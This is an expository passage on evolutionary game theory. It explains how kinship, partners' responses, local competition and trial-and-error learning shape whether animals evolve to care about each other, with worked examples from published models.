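Working out the best response to each partner takes more thought than always doing the same thing. For one game, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the extra thought lowers a player's payoff at all, the only stable population is the one in which everybody always takes the selfish equilibrium action. On the lake, that means always fishing 4. The spiteful population is no longer stable because a fisher who always fishes 4.17 does slightly better than the residents it copies. The caring team is unstable for the same reason.

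Animals and people face many kinds of interaction, though, and a fixed type needs an action for each. An individual with a preference can work out what to do from one number, the weight it puts on its partner's payoff. Alger makes the related point that a preference also guides its bearer in unfamiliar situations, but the complexity argument applies even when every situation is familiar.

DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise a strategy by 0.00001 for the ability to work out a response, and by a further amount for each number it stores. With two games, a fixed type that plays a different action in each must store two numbers, while an individual with a preference stores one. The question is how large the penalty per number must be for the preference to win.

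They answered it by simulating ten individuals, some with fixed actions and some with preferences, who play two versions of Bester and Güth's game for 30 rounds. In each round an individual usually switches to the strategy that would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population. Occasionally it switches to a random strategy instead, with a probability that starts at 1 per cent and falls to zero. They note that this models learning over a lifetime better than genetic inheritance.

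One set of simulations mixed a lake-like game (k = −1/2) with a team-like game (k = 1/2). Payoffs were a hundredth of those in the lake and team examples, because m was 1 instead of 10. With no charge per number, the population usually ended up taking the selfish equilibrium actions. At intermediate charges, the population alternated between selfish individuals who adjust and fixed types who exploit them. With a charge of 0.0015, the population evolved a stable preference in every mixture of the two games.

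When the two games are equally common, a fixed type with the best action for each game earns about 0.0014 more per interaction than residents with the stable weight of about 0.15. But it has to store one more number than they do, so it loses this advantage if storing that number reduces its payoff by more than about 0.0014 per interaction.

That cost is about 150 times the assumed cost of working out a response, and DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this might look unrealistic. Drawing on work by David Cooper, they answer that the two costs are different in kind. An individual develops the ability to reason about partners once, so its cost might only break ties between strategies that do equally well. But the individual has to learn a separate rule for every situation and recognise when each rule applies.

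The outcome depends on whether the charge for the extra number exceeds the fixed type's gain from it, so the ratio may be the wrong thing to worry about. A charge of 0.0015 is only about half a per cent of what the individuals earn, and a smaller charge is enough when there are more different games. With eleven equally common games, each needing its own action, and the same average gain from tailoring actions, a charge of about 0.00014 would do. However, a single action might serve well enough for several similar games. In the simulations, a fixed type with one action won when the two games were nearly identical or when one of them was extremely rare.

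The reply also depends on reasoning taking little energy. If working out its responses took an individual as much energy as remembering an extra action, the preference would have no advantage with two games. Nobody has measured either amount, and DiGiovanni and colleagues say that doing so properly would need an accurate model of how much energy different kinds of thinking use.

When the charge is high enough, the winning preference is a compromise between the games, though sometimes an uneven one. With games of k = −0.75 and k = 0.05, spite evolved even if the harmful game was fairly rare. Once that game made up about a tenth of interactions, making it more common hardly changed the weight. With k = −0.05 and k = 0.75, the same pattern held for care. The game with the stronger interaction largely determines the outcome because partners respond most in it.

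Saving on rules therefore doesn't guarantee a better outcome for the population. In simulations that mixed games with k = −1/2 and k = 1/2, populations with a preference earned the most as long as the harmful game made up no more than about 70 per cent of interactions. At 90 per cent, the population became spiteful and earned nearly the least.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use the same kind of cost against the secret handshake. A handshaker has to recognise other handshakers and choose a different equilibrium with them, so its strategy should cost more than a fixed action or an ordinary preference. In a single game, a rare handshaker can't recover this cost from residents who always take the selfish equilibrium action. They conjecture that a high enough cost would also keep handshakers out for several games at once, but they don't prove or simulate this.

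The strength of this protection depends on how much the handshake lowers fitness. Suppose the residents always fish 4 and earn 16, and the handshake lowers fitness by 0.01. Handshakers lose 0.01 in every meeting but gain 0.67 when they meet each other, so they do better than the residents once they make up more than 1.5 per cent of the population. In a population of a hundred fishers, three handshakers would be enough.

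## Relatives in groups who respond to each other

Hamilton's rule deals with relatives, and the food game with unrelated monkeys that respond to each other. Many animals have partners that are both related and responsive. Vampire bats share food reciprocally with relatives as well as non-relatives. In cooperatively breeding species, helpers usually live among kin, and the group may evict a member that doesn't help. To predict how much such animals should care about each other, we need to know how relatedness r and the response coefficient ρ combine.

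### One condition for both

Take a rare mutant that cares slightly more than the residents. Its partner responds to it, and with probability r is a mutant too. The averages are the same as for *Homo moralis*: for each extra unit of help that its care produces, the mutant gives 1 + rρ units more in all and receives r + ρ units more. If a unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, extra care spreads when b(r + ρ) is greater than c(1 + rρ), that is, when

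b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

In *Behavioral Responses in Structured Populations Pave the Way to Group Optimality*, Akçay and Van Cleve (2012) worked out this condition for animals that adjust their behaviour to each other in small steps. It also holds in their repeated game between cooperators and defectors who sometimes copy each other.

If partners don't respond to each other, ρ is zero and the condition is b/c > 1/r, which is Hamilton's rule. If they are unrelated, r is zero and the condition is b/c > 1/ρ. r and ρ are interchangeable in the formula, but their sum can't replace them. If both are 1/4, for example, help spreads when b/c exceeds 1.0625/0.5 = 2.125, whereas putting their sum, 1/2, in place of r in Hamilton's rule would give a threshold of 2.

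The difference comes from the product rρ on the cost side. A caring individual with a caring relative receives more help, responds by helping more, and bears the cost of that extra help. In the repeated game with c = 1 and b = 2.05, a cooperator earns 1.05 per round with another cooperator and −0.39 with a defector. A rare cooperator that meets another cooperator a quarter of the time therefore averages −0.03, less than the 0 that defectors earn from each other. With b = 2.2, it averages +0.03 and spreads.

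At r = ρ = 1/4 the error is small, but it grows quickly as they rise. With both at 0.8, adding them gives a threshold of 0.625, so help could spread even when the giver lost more than the receiver gained. The correct threshold is 1.025. It never falls below 1 between partners, because 1 + rρ exceeds r + ρ by (1 − r)(1 − ρ).

Van Cleve and Akçay found mistakes of this sort in published work. In 2011, David Queller had extended Hamilton's rule, which already had a term for kinship, by adding a term for partners' responses. This is correct only if an individual's partners respond to its behavior and it never responds to theirs. Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli had proposed measuring how much more help cooperators receive than defectors, whatever the reason. Their method gives a threshold of 2.5 in the example above because it leaves out how responding affects the amount of help each type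 gives.

The condition also assumes that a unit of help is worth the same whatever the partner does. Suppose instead that two cooperators who meet each get a bonus of 0.1, with b = 2, c = 1, and r and ρ still at 1/4. A rare cooperator does slightly worse than the defectors around it (by 0.013 per round) because it seldom gets the bonus. Once cooperators are common, they get it nearly all the time and do better than defectors by 0.038. So a population of cooperators and a population of defectors are both stable, and which one evolves depends on how common cooperators were at the start.

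### How much to care about a sibling

An individual with weight α on its partner's payoff stops adding help when c = αb. Selection stops changing the weight when c(1 + rρ) = b(r + ρ). Both hold only if

α = (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ).

The same expression gave the weight that *Homo moralis* puts on what would happen if everyone did the same. The two weights can still differ, because ρ depends on the preference. In the team with k = 1/2 and r = 1/4, the stable weight is 0.59 for the altruist and 0.42 for *Homo moralis*, because the altruist responds more strongly to its partner.

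Subtracting r from the stable weight gives ρ(1 − r²)/(1 + rρ), which has the same sign as ρ. When payoffs are added, ρ is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Relatives should therefore care about each other more than their relatedness implies if their actions are complements, less if their actions are substitutes, and exactly as much if neither. Alger and Weibull prove the same result by a different route in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*. In *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, Alger and Weibull (2012) conclude that social dilemmas produce less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts when actions are substitutes, and more when they are complements.

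For full siblings, r is 1/2. If ρ is 0.2, the stable weight is 0.7/1.1 = 0.64, and a sibling helps whenever b is at least 1.57 times c. If ρ is −0.2, the stable weight is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, and a sibling helps only when b is at least 3 times c. Hamilton's rule gives a threshold of 2, so it predicts too little help in the first case and too much in the second.

Hamilton's rule still holds if one counts the consequences of caring rather than those of a single act. Suppose ρ = −0.2 for two siblings, and an act has c = 1 and b = 3. The helper loses 1 from the act and another 0.6 because its sibling gives 0.2 less. The sibling gains 3 from the help and saves 0.2 by giving less. Siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so this gain of 3.2 counts as 1.6, which equals the helper's loss. Alger and Weibull make this point by treating the weights placed on others' payoffs as the strategies in a larger game,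 where the rule holds as usual.

The table applies the formula to the team and the lake. In the team, selfish partners earn 44.44 each, and the most a pair can earn is 50 each. On the lake, the corresponding payoffs are 16 and 16.67.

| | Strangers who know each other's preferences | Siblings who don't | Siblings who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team: stable weight | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Team: payoff to each | 46.88 | 48.00 | 49.48 |
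| Lake: stable weight | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Lake: payoff to each | 15.63 | 16.53 | 16.30 |

Siblings who know each other's preferences do better in the team than siblings who don't, but worse on the lake. Even on the lake, kinship is strong enough to turn spite into mild care.

In *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, Alger and Weibull (2009) studied two siblings who work to produce output. Luck affects how much each gets, and the luckier one can share. The stable weight on a sibling's payoff is lower than relatedness. This fits the pattern for substitutes, presumably because a sibling who is sure of help has less reason to work.

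Researchers could test these predictions, since both numbers are measurable. Quantitative geneticists already estimate how much one animal's trait changes with its partner's, which they call ψ, and ψ converts directly into ρ. But according to Van Cleve and Akçay, most of these studies reveal little about how the response interacts with relatedness. Exceptions include studies of guppies and of wild dolphins.

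### Groups that share a public good

A public good is something that members contribute to and others benefit from, such as a shared lookout or a joint hunt. Suppose a group has N members, and one more unit of effort by a member lowers its own payoff by c and raises each other member's payoff by b. Each of the others responds by changing its effort by ρ.

Three effects decide whether extra care spreads. The carer pays c and receives ρb from each of the N − 1 others. Each relative that also cares gives the individual b directly, though the individual pays ρc for responding to it. The third effect doesn't exist in pairs. When an individual's sister in a group of ten gives more, the eight other members also respond by giving more, and the individual benefits from their effort as well. Adding everything up, extra care spreads when

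(N − 1)b/c > (1 + (N − 1)rρ)/(r + ρ + (N − 2)rρ).

The left side is the total benefit to the rest of the group for each unit of cost. With N = 2, the condition reduces to the one for pairs. In larger groups, the simple sum r + ρ can overstate or understate the benefit required. In a group of ten with r and ρ both at 0.1, the sum implies that the total benefit must be 5 times the cost, but 3.9 times is enough. With both at 0.5, the sum slightly understates the benefit required.

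The group does best when members add effort until the total benefit of the last unit equals its cost. An individual that weighs its groupmates' payoffs by α does this only if α = 1. The stable weight falls short of 1 by

(1 − r)(1 − ρ)/(1 + (N − 1)rρ).

So the shortfall disappears if either r or ρ is 1, whatever the value of the other. When r = 1, a mutant's groupmates are all mutants, so none of them can profit at a resident's expense. When ρ = 1, everybody matches any change, so an individual that slacks makes the whole group slack and ends up worse off.

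Perfect kinship and perfect matching are both rare, but moderate values of the two together have nearly the same effect. Suppose each unit of an individual's effort brings the others a fixed total benefit, and the effort lowers the individual's own payoff in proportion to its square. The table gives the stable weight, and in brackets the payoff as a share of the best possible, taking r and ρ as given.

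| r | ρ | Pair | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 (75%) | 0.50 (75%) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 (72%) | 0.64 (87%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 (96%) | 0.92 (99%) |

For members to get 99 per cent of the best payoff, r and ρ need to be only about 0.46 each in the group of ten, compared with 0.63 in a pair. Akçay calculated how strong the response must be at each level of relatedness and likewise concluded that moderate values of both are enough. The food game gives a similar result. If the monkeys were siblings, their stable β would be 0.76 and they would get almost 99 per cent of the best payoff, whereas unrelated monkeys get 84 per cent.

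The advantage of large groups in the table depends on ρ staying the same as the group grows. This is a strong assumption. In a group of ten, each member would have to notice when any one of the nine others changes its effort, and change its own by half as much.

### Why selection may not get there

A group with ρ = 1 will stay at its best outcome, but selection won't necessarily lead a population there. If members of a pair care slightly less than they would at the best outcome, they give too little, so b is greater than c, which favours more care. But they also respond less to each other, so giving brings less in return, which favours less care.

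Suppose the population has fallen short of its best outcome, so that b = 1.05 and c = 1, and the response has dropped from 1 to 0.9. By the condition for pairs, extra care spreads if 1.05(r + 0.9) is greater than 1 + 0.9r, which means r must be above 0.37. If relatedness is lower, selection reduces care further and the population moves away from its best outcome. Relatedness helps because a related partner's extra effort makes up for some of the missing response.

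The threshold depends on how quickly the response weakens as care declines. In Van Cleve and Akçay's general test, the response that the animals' preferences produce must grow more slowly, as effort rises, than the response that would just balance costs and benefits. In Akçay's example of a public goods game, the threshold relatedness is between about 0.26 and 0.40, depending on how complementary the members' efforts are. Full siblings would be above this range, and half-siblings, at 0.25, just below it.

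### Do groups have to be clones?

These results bear on an old dispute about whether natural selection can adapt whole groups as it adapts individual bodies. Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) separates two ideas that biologists often confuse. Group selection is the part of evolutionary change that comes from some groups reproducing more than others, and it occurs in many populations. Group adaptation is the stronger idea that selection shapes the group's traits as if the group were one agent trying to maximise its own reproduction.

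Gardner and Grafen looked for six mathematical links between selection and this kind of maximising. One is that selection has nothing left to act on when every group is doing as well as it can. All six hold if the members of each group are genetically identical, four hold if something prevents members from competing with each other, and none holds in general. They also conclude that policing, where members punish those who cheat, cannot be a group adaptation, because a group of clones would have no cheating to punish.

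Akçay objects that Gardner and Grafen left out behavioural responses, and that their negative conclusions follow from that omission. If ρ = 1 is enough for a group to reach its best outcome, groups don't need to be clonal, and the preferences that produce the response might count as group adaptations.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. When everybody matches everybody else's effort exactly, all members of a group earn the same, so no member can outcompete another. This is Gardner and Grafen's second case, in which something represses competition within the group, here the members' own behaviour. Gardner and Grafen also set a stricter standard than Akçay and Van Cleve. They require selection to drive groups towards the optimum whatever the payoffs, whereas Akçay and Van Cleve show that it does so for some payoffs and a particular family of preferences, above a certain relatedness.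 Akçay and Van Cleve's result is more useful for understanding whether unrelated or loosely related animals can behave as their group's interest requires, but it doesn't show that groups in general are adapted units.

Okasha and Paternotte, in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, later re-examined when the links hold and argued that they can be understood in two ways, with different implications. Gardner and Grafen had also assumed that all group members belong to the same class, which excludes colonies with queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2026) extend the formal theory to species in which the division between queens and workers is permanent.

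### When relatives are also rivals

So far, a higher payoff has meant more descendants. But if offspring settle close to home, they compete with the neighbours' offspring for the same places, so helping a neighbour creates competitors for one's own young. Animals that live among relatives because they stay put face this competition too.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, analysed a population spread over very many patches with N adults each. In one version, a single adult per patch dies in each period. Each offspring migrates to another patch with probability m, and the rest compete with each other and with immigrants for the free place. Relatedness between patch neighbours is then

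r = (1 − m)/(1 − m + Nm),

so it is high when patches are small and few offspring leave.

If differences in payoff are small, an individual's fitness rises with its own payoff minus (1 − m)² times the average payoff in its patch. The first factor of 1 − m is the chance that its own offspring stay and compete at home, and the second is the chance that a neighbour's do. Counting these losses along with the benefits to relatives gives an effective relatedness of (1 − m)/(N + 1 − m), which replaces r in the conditions above. With one offspring in ten migrating, the values are:

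| Adults in the patch | Relatedness | Effective relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Local competition cancels most of the effect of kinship. A pair in this population with ρ = 0.2 has a stable weight of 0.48, compared with the 0.88 expected from their relatedness of 0.82. If all adults died in every period instead of one per patch, the cancellation would be complete and neighbours would evolve to treat each other like strangers, however closely related they were.

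Effective relatedness in these patches can't exceed 1/(N + 1), which is a third for a pair and a quarter for a group of three. If the threshold of 0.26 to 0.40 from Akçay's example applied here, staying at home would be barely enough for some pairs to reach their best outcome, but not for larger groups. Families do better if siblings help each other in the nest and then scatter to compete with the whole population, because they keep their full relatedness of one half.

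The opposite order produces spite. Suppose the young compete for food where they are born, and the survivors then travel so far that every adult ends up with an unrelated partner. A partner's success then comes entirely at the expense of one's own offspring. In a pair, the stable weight on the partner's payoff is −1 for any response between −1 and 1. Each animal would give up one unit of payoff to deprive the other of slightly more than one.

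A milder form of the same effect let hidden spite spread among ten fishers, where r is −1/9 because nobody meets itself.

Lehmann and colleagues also ask what animals in such a population would appear to want. There is no simple answer in general, because a mutant's success depends on how its local family grows and dies out over many generations. If selection is weak, so that traits hardly affect the size of these families, individuals behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own payoff, the payoff they would get if everybody in the group did the same, and the difference between their own payoff and their neighbours'. The first two terms make up *Homo moralis*, and the third is rivalry. For a pair with a fifth of offspring migrating, the weights are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.30. Although the moral weight is large, the animal helps its neighbour only if b is at least 3.5 times c.

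### Offspring that stay near their parents

In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013) simulated a population in which neighbours respond to each other and offspring may or may not stay close to their parents. Individuals occupy 60 per cent of the sites on a 30 by 30 grid, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with everyone on the eight surrounding sites. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.1 while the cooperator loses 1.

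Individuals inherit a "friendliness" between 0 and 1, the share of their concern that goes to their neighbours' average payoff. In each period they choose whatever would have been best, by this standard, against their neighbours' last choices. Those below about 0.05 always defect, and those above 0.48 always cooperate. The ones in between cooperate if enough of their neighbours did. At a friendliness of 0.2, for example, they need nearly two cooperating neighbours for each defecting one.

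In simulations by Grund and colleagues, only payoffs determined who reproduced. Every run started with purely selfish defectors, and mutations lowered friendliness more often than they raised it. Selfishness persisted when offspring landed on random empty sites. When offspring instead took the empty site closest to their parent, the population stayed selfish for a while and then became friendly and cooperative within a few generations.

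A lone unconditional cooperator does badly. The model adds a constant of 8 to payoffs to keep reproduction rates positive, so a cooperator that loses 5 to five defecting neighbours scores 3, while a typical defector scores 8. With five cooperating neighbours, the cooperator scores 13, but it would take very long for enough unconditional cooperators to be born side by side. Mutation also produces individuals with intermediate friendliness, who behave like defectors until an unconditional cooperator appears among them and then begin to cooperate one after another. If offspring stay close, the cluster of cooperators grows.

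Kinship, in the sense used here, explains much of why friendliness evolves in Grund and colleagues' model, although they distinguish it from earlier models that relied on genetic favouritism. A child that inherits its parent's friendliness and settles next door raises r. The payoffs also favour friendliness. Cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 1 if the neighbour defects and by only 0.1 if the neighbour cooperates, so the actions are strong complements, and relatives who respond to each other should care most when this is so. The change to friendliness still occurred when the temptation to defect was about 1.3, provided that enough offspring stayed close.

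Grund and colleagues suggest that differences in how far people move between generations may explain why concern for others varies around the world. Their model leaves out most of the local competition that weakens care in the patches. Parents compete with the whole population, not just their neighbours, for the chance to reproduce. Since 40 per cent of sites are empty, a friendly neighbour's child also seldom takes a place that one's own child needs. Care would be harder to evolve if offspring had to compete with the neighbours' offspring for the few places that deaths leave free.

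## Learners who find cooperation rewarding

In the models so far, individuals adjust their actions until neither partner can do better by its own objective. Many animals instead learn by trial and error, repeating actions that felt good and dropping those that felt bad. Glucose is rewarding to many animals without any learning, and an animal can then learn to pull a lever that delivers it. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) ask whether cooperating with a partner could evolve to be rewarding in the same way.

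In the model, pairs form at random in a large population and stay together for many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the usual cost c and benefit b. After each round, both players see the outcome. Each player inherits four numbers that determine how rewarding or punishing it finds each possible outcome: both cooperate, it cooperates alone, it defects alone, or both defect. These feelings determine what the player learns, while its average payoff determines how many offspring it leaves. A costly act can therefore evolve to feel good if that feeling leads the player to learn behavior that raises its payoff.

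### The learning rule

Each player keeps one running value for cooperating and another for defecting. After a round, it changes only the value of the action it has just taken:

new value = old value + γ·u,

where u is the inherited reward for that outcome (negative if it is a punishment) and γ is the learning rate, which shrinks as the game goes on. The player usually chooses the action with the higher value but sometimes tries the other. In the simulations, a player whose value for cooperating is ahead by 1 cooperates 88 per cent of the time.

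Two learners keep repeating an outcome only if both find it rewarding. If mutual cooperation feels good to one and bad to the other, each repetition makes the first more likely to cooperate and the second less likely, until the second defects. If it feels good to both, each repetition makes the next more likely, and small departures from cooperation die out.

The players do not compare their reward with what the other action would have given. Two players whose rewards equal their payoffs can therefore cooperate indefinitely, because cooperation keeps producing a reward, even though either would earn more by defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, their cooperation tends to grow if each cooperates more than two thirds of the time and to collapse if each cooperates less. With b = 10, the threshold falls to 55 per cent. Because learning slows down, a few lucky or unlucky rounds at the start can determine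 whether the pair ends up cooperating. No general formula gives the chance of that outcome, so Dridi and Akçay leave it unspecified in their analysis and let their simulations determine it.

### Four types of learner

The analysis compares four types, which differ in which outcomes feel good (+) and which feel bad (−).

| Type | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
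| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |

Realistic learners enjoy outcomes that give them a positive payoff and dislike those that give them a negative one. Other-regard learners enjoy every outcome in which their partner gains, which is every outcome in which they themselves cooperate. Manipulators enjoy any outcome in which their partner cooperates. Selfish learners enjoy defecting and dislike mutual cooperation, even though it gives them a good payoff. The selfish individuals of earlier sections, who care only about their own payoff, would be Realistic here.

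Selfish learners always end up defecting, while Other-regard learners always end up cooperating, even with a partner that never cooperates. Two Realistic learners may settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on luck. A Realistic learner paired with an Other-regard learner either joins in the cooperation or learns to exploit it.

Realistic learners can always invade a Selfish population. They learn to defect against Selfish partners, so they earn 0 in those meetings, just as Selfish players do, but they sometimes cooperate with each other. As with the secret handshake, the mutants gain an advantage only when they meet each other, but they need no signal because each learns from its partner's behaviour.

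Manipulators, Selfish learners and Realistic learners can all invade a population of Other-regard learners, because each at least sometimes learns to defect against a partner that keeps cooperating, and then earns b instead of b − c. Other-regard learners can't invade Manipulators or Selfish learners. They can invade Realistic learners, but only if Realistic learners cooperate more often with Other-regard learners than with each other and b is large enough relative to c.

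Suppose, for illustration, that b = 3 and c = 1, and that 30 per cent of Realistic pairs end up cooperating, compared with 70 per cent of pairs with one Realistic and one Other-regard learner. The table gives the average payoff to the learner in each row.

| | Realistic partner | Other-regard partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Other-regard | 1.1 | 2 | −1 |
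| Selfish | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A rare Other-regard learner among Realistic ones earns 1.1 while they earn 0.6, so its type spreads. As Other-regard learners become common, exploiting them yields more, and the two types balance at 62.5 per cent Other-regard, where each earns 1.66. A Selfish learner would earn 1.88 in this mixture, so it invades too, and the population settles at about 48 per cent Realistic, 41 per cent Other-regard and 12 per cent Selfish, with an average payoff of 1.22. These figures leave out Manipulators, whose success depends on further assumptions about how their pairs learn. Other-regard learners care unconditionally, and without Realistic learners in the population, Selfish learners would replace them entirely.

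Manipulators can form a stable population on their own, even though they have no concern for their partner's welfare. When one meets a persistent defector, both of its actions feel bad, so it keeps switching between them. If cooperating alone feels three times as bad as mutual defection, it cooperates a quarter of the time. Two Manipulators learn to cooperate if cooperating alone feels at least as bad as defecting alone feels good. With the payoffs above, they then earn 2 each. A Selfish invader earns 3 whenever its Manipulator partner cooperates, so it fails if Manipulators cooperate with defectors less than two thirds of the time.

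### When all four rewards evolve freely

Dridi and Akçay also simulated populations of 2,000 in which each of the four rewards could take any value between −10 and 10. The games lasted 150 rounds, and the ratio b/c varied from run to run. The simulation tested one mutant at a time, and each mutant either replaced the residents or disappeared. The results therefore show the share of evolutionary time during which each type made up the whole population. A mixture like the one above can't arise in this set-up, which may partly explain why Other-regard isn't among the common types.

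Classifying the four rewards by sign gives sixteen types, and six of them each held the population more than a tenth of the time. Selfish and Manipulator are two of them. The others are:

- Avoid Sucker's Payoff, which dislikes only cooperating alone and learns the same outcomes as Realistic.
- Matcher, which likes the outcomes in which both players do the same thing.
- Pareto, which likes only mutual cooperation.
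- Anti-Cooperation, which likes everything except mutual cooperation.

When the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost (b/c) is low, Avoid Sucker's Payoff is the most common type and few mutants can displace it. As b/c rises, Manipulator, Matcher and Pareto displace it more often, and the population cooperates more. All of these types enjoy mutual cooperation and dislike cooperating alone. Dridi and Akçay conclude that conditionally cooperative rewards tend to be stable, and note that learners with such rewards behave much like players who copy their partner's last move.

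The population is Selfish about 15 to 20 per cent of the time at every ratio. At high ratios, Selfish is the most common single type, because the time that Avoid Sucker's Payoff loses is split among several cooperative types that keep replacing one another. Among the six common types, only Avoid Sucker's Payoff and Matcher can invade a Selfish population, and Matcher mutants seldom arise there because mutations usually change the rewards only a little.

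The preprint of *Learning to cooperate* (2016) gives figures for four ratios between 2 and 8. Mutual cooperation felt good 56 to 59 per cent of the time. With no selection, any outcome should feel good about half the time, so selection for enjoying mutual cooperation looks weak. Selection against enjoying cooperation with a defector is much clearer, since that outcome felt good only 11 to 28 per cent of the time. Mutual defection was the most rewarding outcome on average, although it ranks only third in payoff. A learner that feels good about mutual defection quickly settles into defecting against a Selfish partner, which limits its losses. In these simulations, selection shaped the learners' protection against exploitation more than their enjoyment of mutual cooperation.

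The protection takes time to work. Games of 50 rounds gave essentially the same results as games of 150, but with 10 rounds Selfish was the most common type at every ratio. A Selfish learner learns to defect quickly because defecting is rewarding whatever its partner does. Conditional cooperators have to find out what sort of partner they have, and in a short game they are still sometimes cooperating with Selfish partners when it ends.

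### Rewards built from both payoffs

Freely evolving rewards don't show directly whether a learner cares about its partner's payoff. In further simulations, the reward for each outcome was the learner's own payoff plus three terms, each with an evolving weight between −1 and 1. The first term was the partner's payoff, with weight α as in earlier sections. The second, with weight β, was the product of the two payoffs after a constant was added to each to keep the product positive. The third, with weight γ (not the learning rate), was the size of the gap between the two payoffs.

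When the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is low, β stays near zero and α and γ are negative, so learners dislike both inequality and their partner's success. Above a threshold ratio, β jumps to about 0.5, while α and γ move closer to zero but stay negative. Care therefore evolves in the multiplied form but not in the added form, as in the food game.

In this case, though, mutual defection among the caring learners gives way to one partner cooperating alone, not to more mutual cooperation. This happens because cooperating alone can feel rewarding. For example, suppose b = 10, c = 1, β = 0.5 and the other two weights are zero. Dridi and Akçay add 3 to each payoff, so cooperating alone feels like −1 + 0.5·2·13 = 12.

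| | Payoff | Reward with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 81 |
| Defects alone | 10 | 23 |
| Cooperates alone | −1 | 12 |
| Both defect | 0 | 4.5 |

These learners find mutual cooperation by far the most rewarding outcome. But they find every outcome rewarding, so a pair can settle into any of them, and a learner that happens to start by cooperating with a defector learns to keep doing so.

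This depends partly on the model's learning rule, in which adding a constant to every reward can turn a punishment into a reward and so allow a new outcome to last. The constant would make no difference to an individual that compares its options. The 4.5 that learners get from mutual defection comes entirely from the added constants. A learner that judged each action against its recent average reward might abandon such outcomes, but it might also abandon mutual cooperation after discovering that being the only one to defect gives a higher reward.

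### Why unconditional care does worse than in the food game

Partners in the food game responded in proportion to small changes in giving, so selection could settle on an intermediate weight. Learners in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, have only two actions. A small change in a reward can affect how likely a pair is to reach an outcome, but it can make a new outcome last only if it changes the reward's sign. A partner that has learned to exploit a cooperator keeps finding exploitation rewarding, so the cooperator gains nothing by being more generous.

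Other-regard learners also cooperate whatever their partner does, as did the monkeys that added their partner's payoff to their own. Selfish mutants could invade both groups. In both models, caring about a partner's payoff lasts if it depends on how the partner behaves.

Learners whose rewards include a product show that conditional concern isn't always enough. They value cooperating alone much less than mutual cooperation, 12 against 81, but they still repeat lone cooperation because they repeat whatever gives them a positive reward. A monkey would act on the difference between the two values, because it keeps comparing giving a little more with giving a little less.

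### Selfish learning against a fairer rule

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let the way players learn evolve. Their players learn whole strategies instead of single actions. A strategy is a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A player can therefore learn to cooperate only with a partner that cooperates, whereas a player in Dridi and Akçay's model needs the right feelings to do this. The same two players play long games together, and between games each considers changing one of its probabilities by up to 0.1.

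A selfish learner accepts a change if it raises its own payoff. A fair learner follows the rival rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning. It accepts changes that raise the two players' total payoff when they earn about the same, and changes that narrow the gap when their payoffs differ. With the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, it tries to raise the total 61 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.1, and only 1 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.3.

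McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs that began with random strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1. Only about 6 per cent of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When one member was a fair learner, most pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

A fair learner can draw a selfish partner out of mutual defection step by step. Since both players earn nothing, their payoffs are equal, and the fair learner accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. Once it cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated, the partner earns more by cooperating. The selfish learner then changes its strategy for its own benefit, and the pair reaches full cooperation.

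The fair rule needs both of its parts, concern for total payoff and concern for equality. A learner that cares only about total payoff ends up cooperating unconditionally, and its selfish partner defects. A learner that cares only about equality usually achieves it, but with low payoffs. Combining fairness with self-interest does about as well as plain selfish learning.

To find out which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues calculated the payoff of each rule against each after a given number of learning steps and let the more successful rule become more common. The outcome depends on how long players have to learn before selection compares them:

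- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over.
- With between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start wins.
- With more than about 60 steps, fair learning spreads even from one player in a thousand.

In all the games they studied, the selfish member of a mixed pair earns at least as much as its fair partner, but selfish learning can still die out, as selfishness did in the team. The need for time also fits the finding that Selfish learners did best in 10-round games, though a learning step here follows a whole repeated game rather than a single round.

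Fair learning can also find less obvious solutions. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector earns 9 and its partner loses 1. Two players do best by taking turns defecting, which gives them 4 each on average. Selfish pairs typically fail to cooperate at all, whereas pairs with a fair learner usually learn to alternate.

The advantage disappears in games where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff. One example is the snowdrift game when taking turns gives a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation. Selfish pairs tend to settle on one partner always cooperating and the other always defecting. This is unfair, but it maximizes the average payoff, and selection among rules depends only on that average. Fair learners can also get stuck in the stag hunt, because if both hunt hares, neither can raise the total payoff by switching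 alone.

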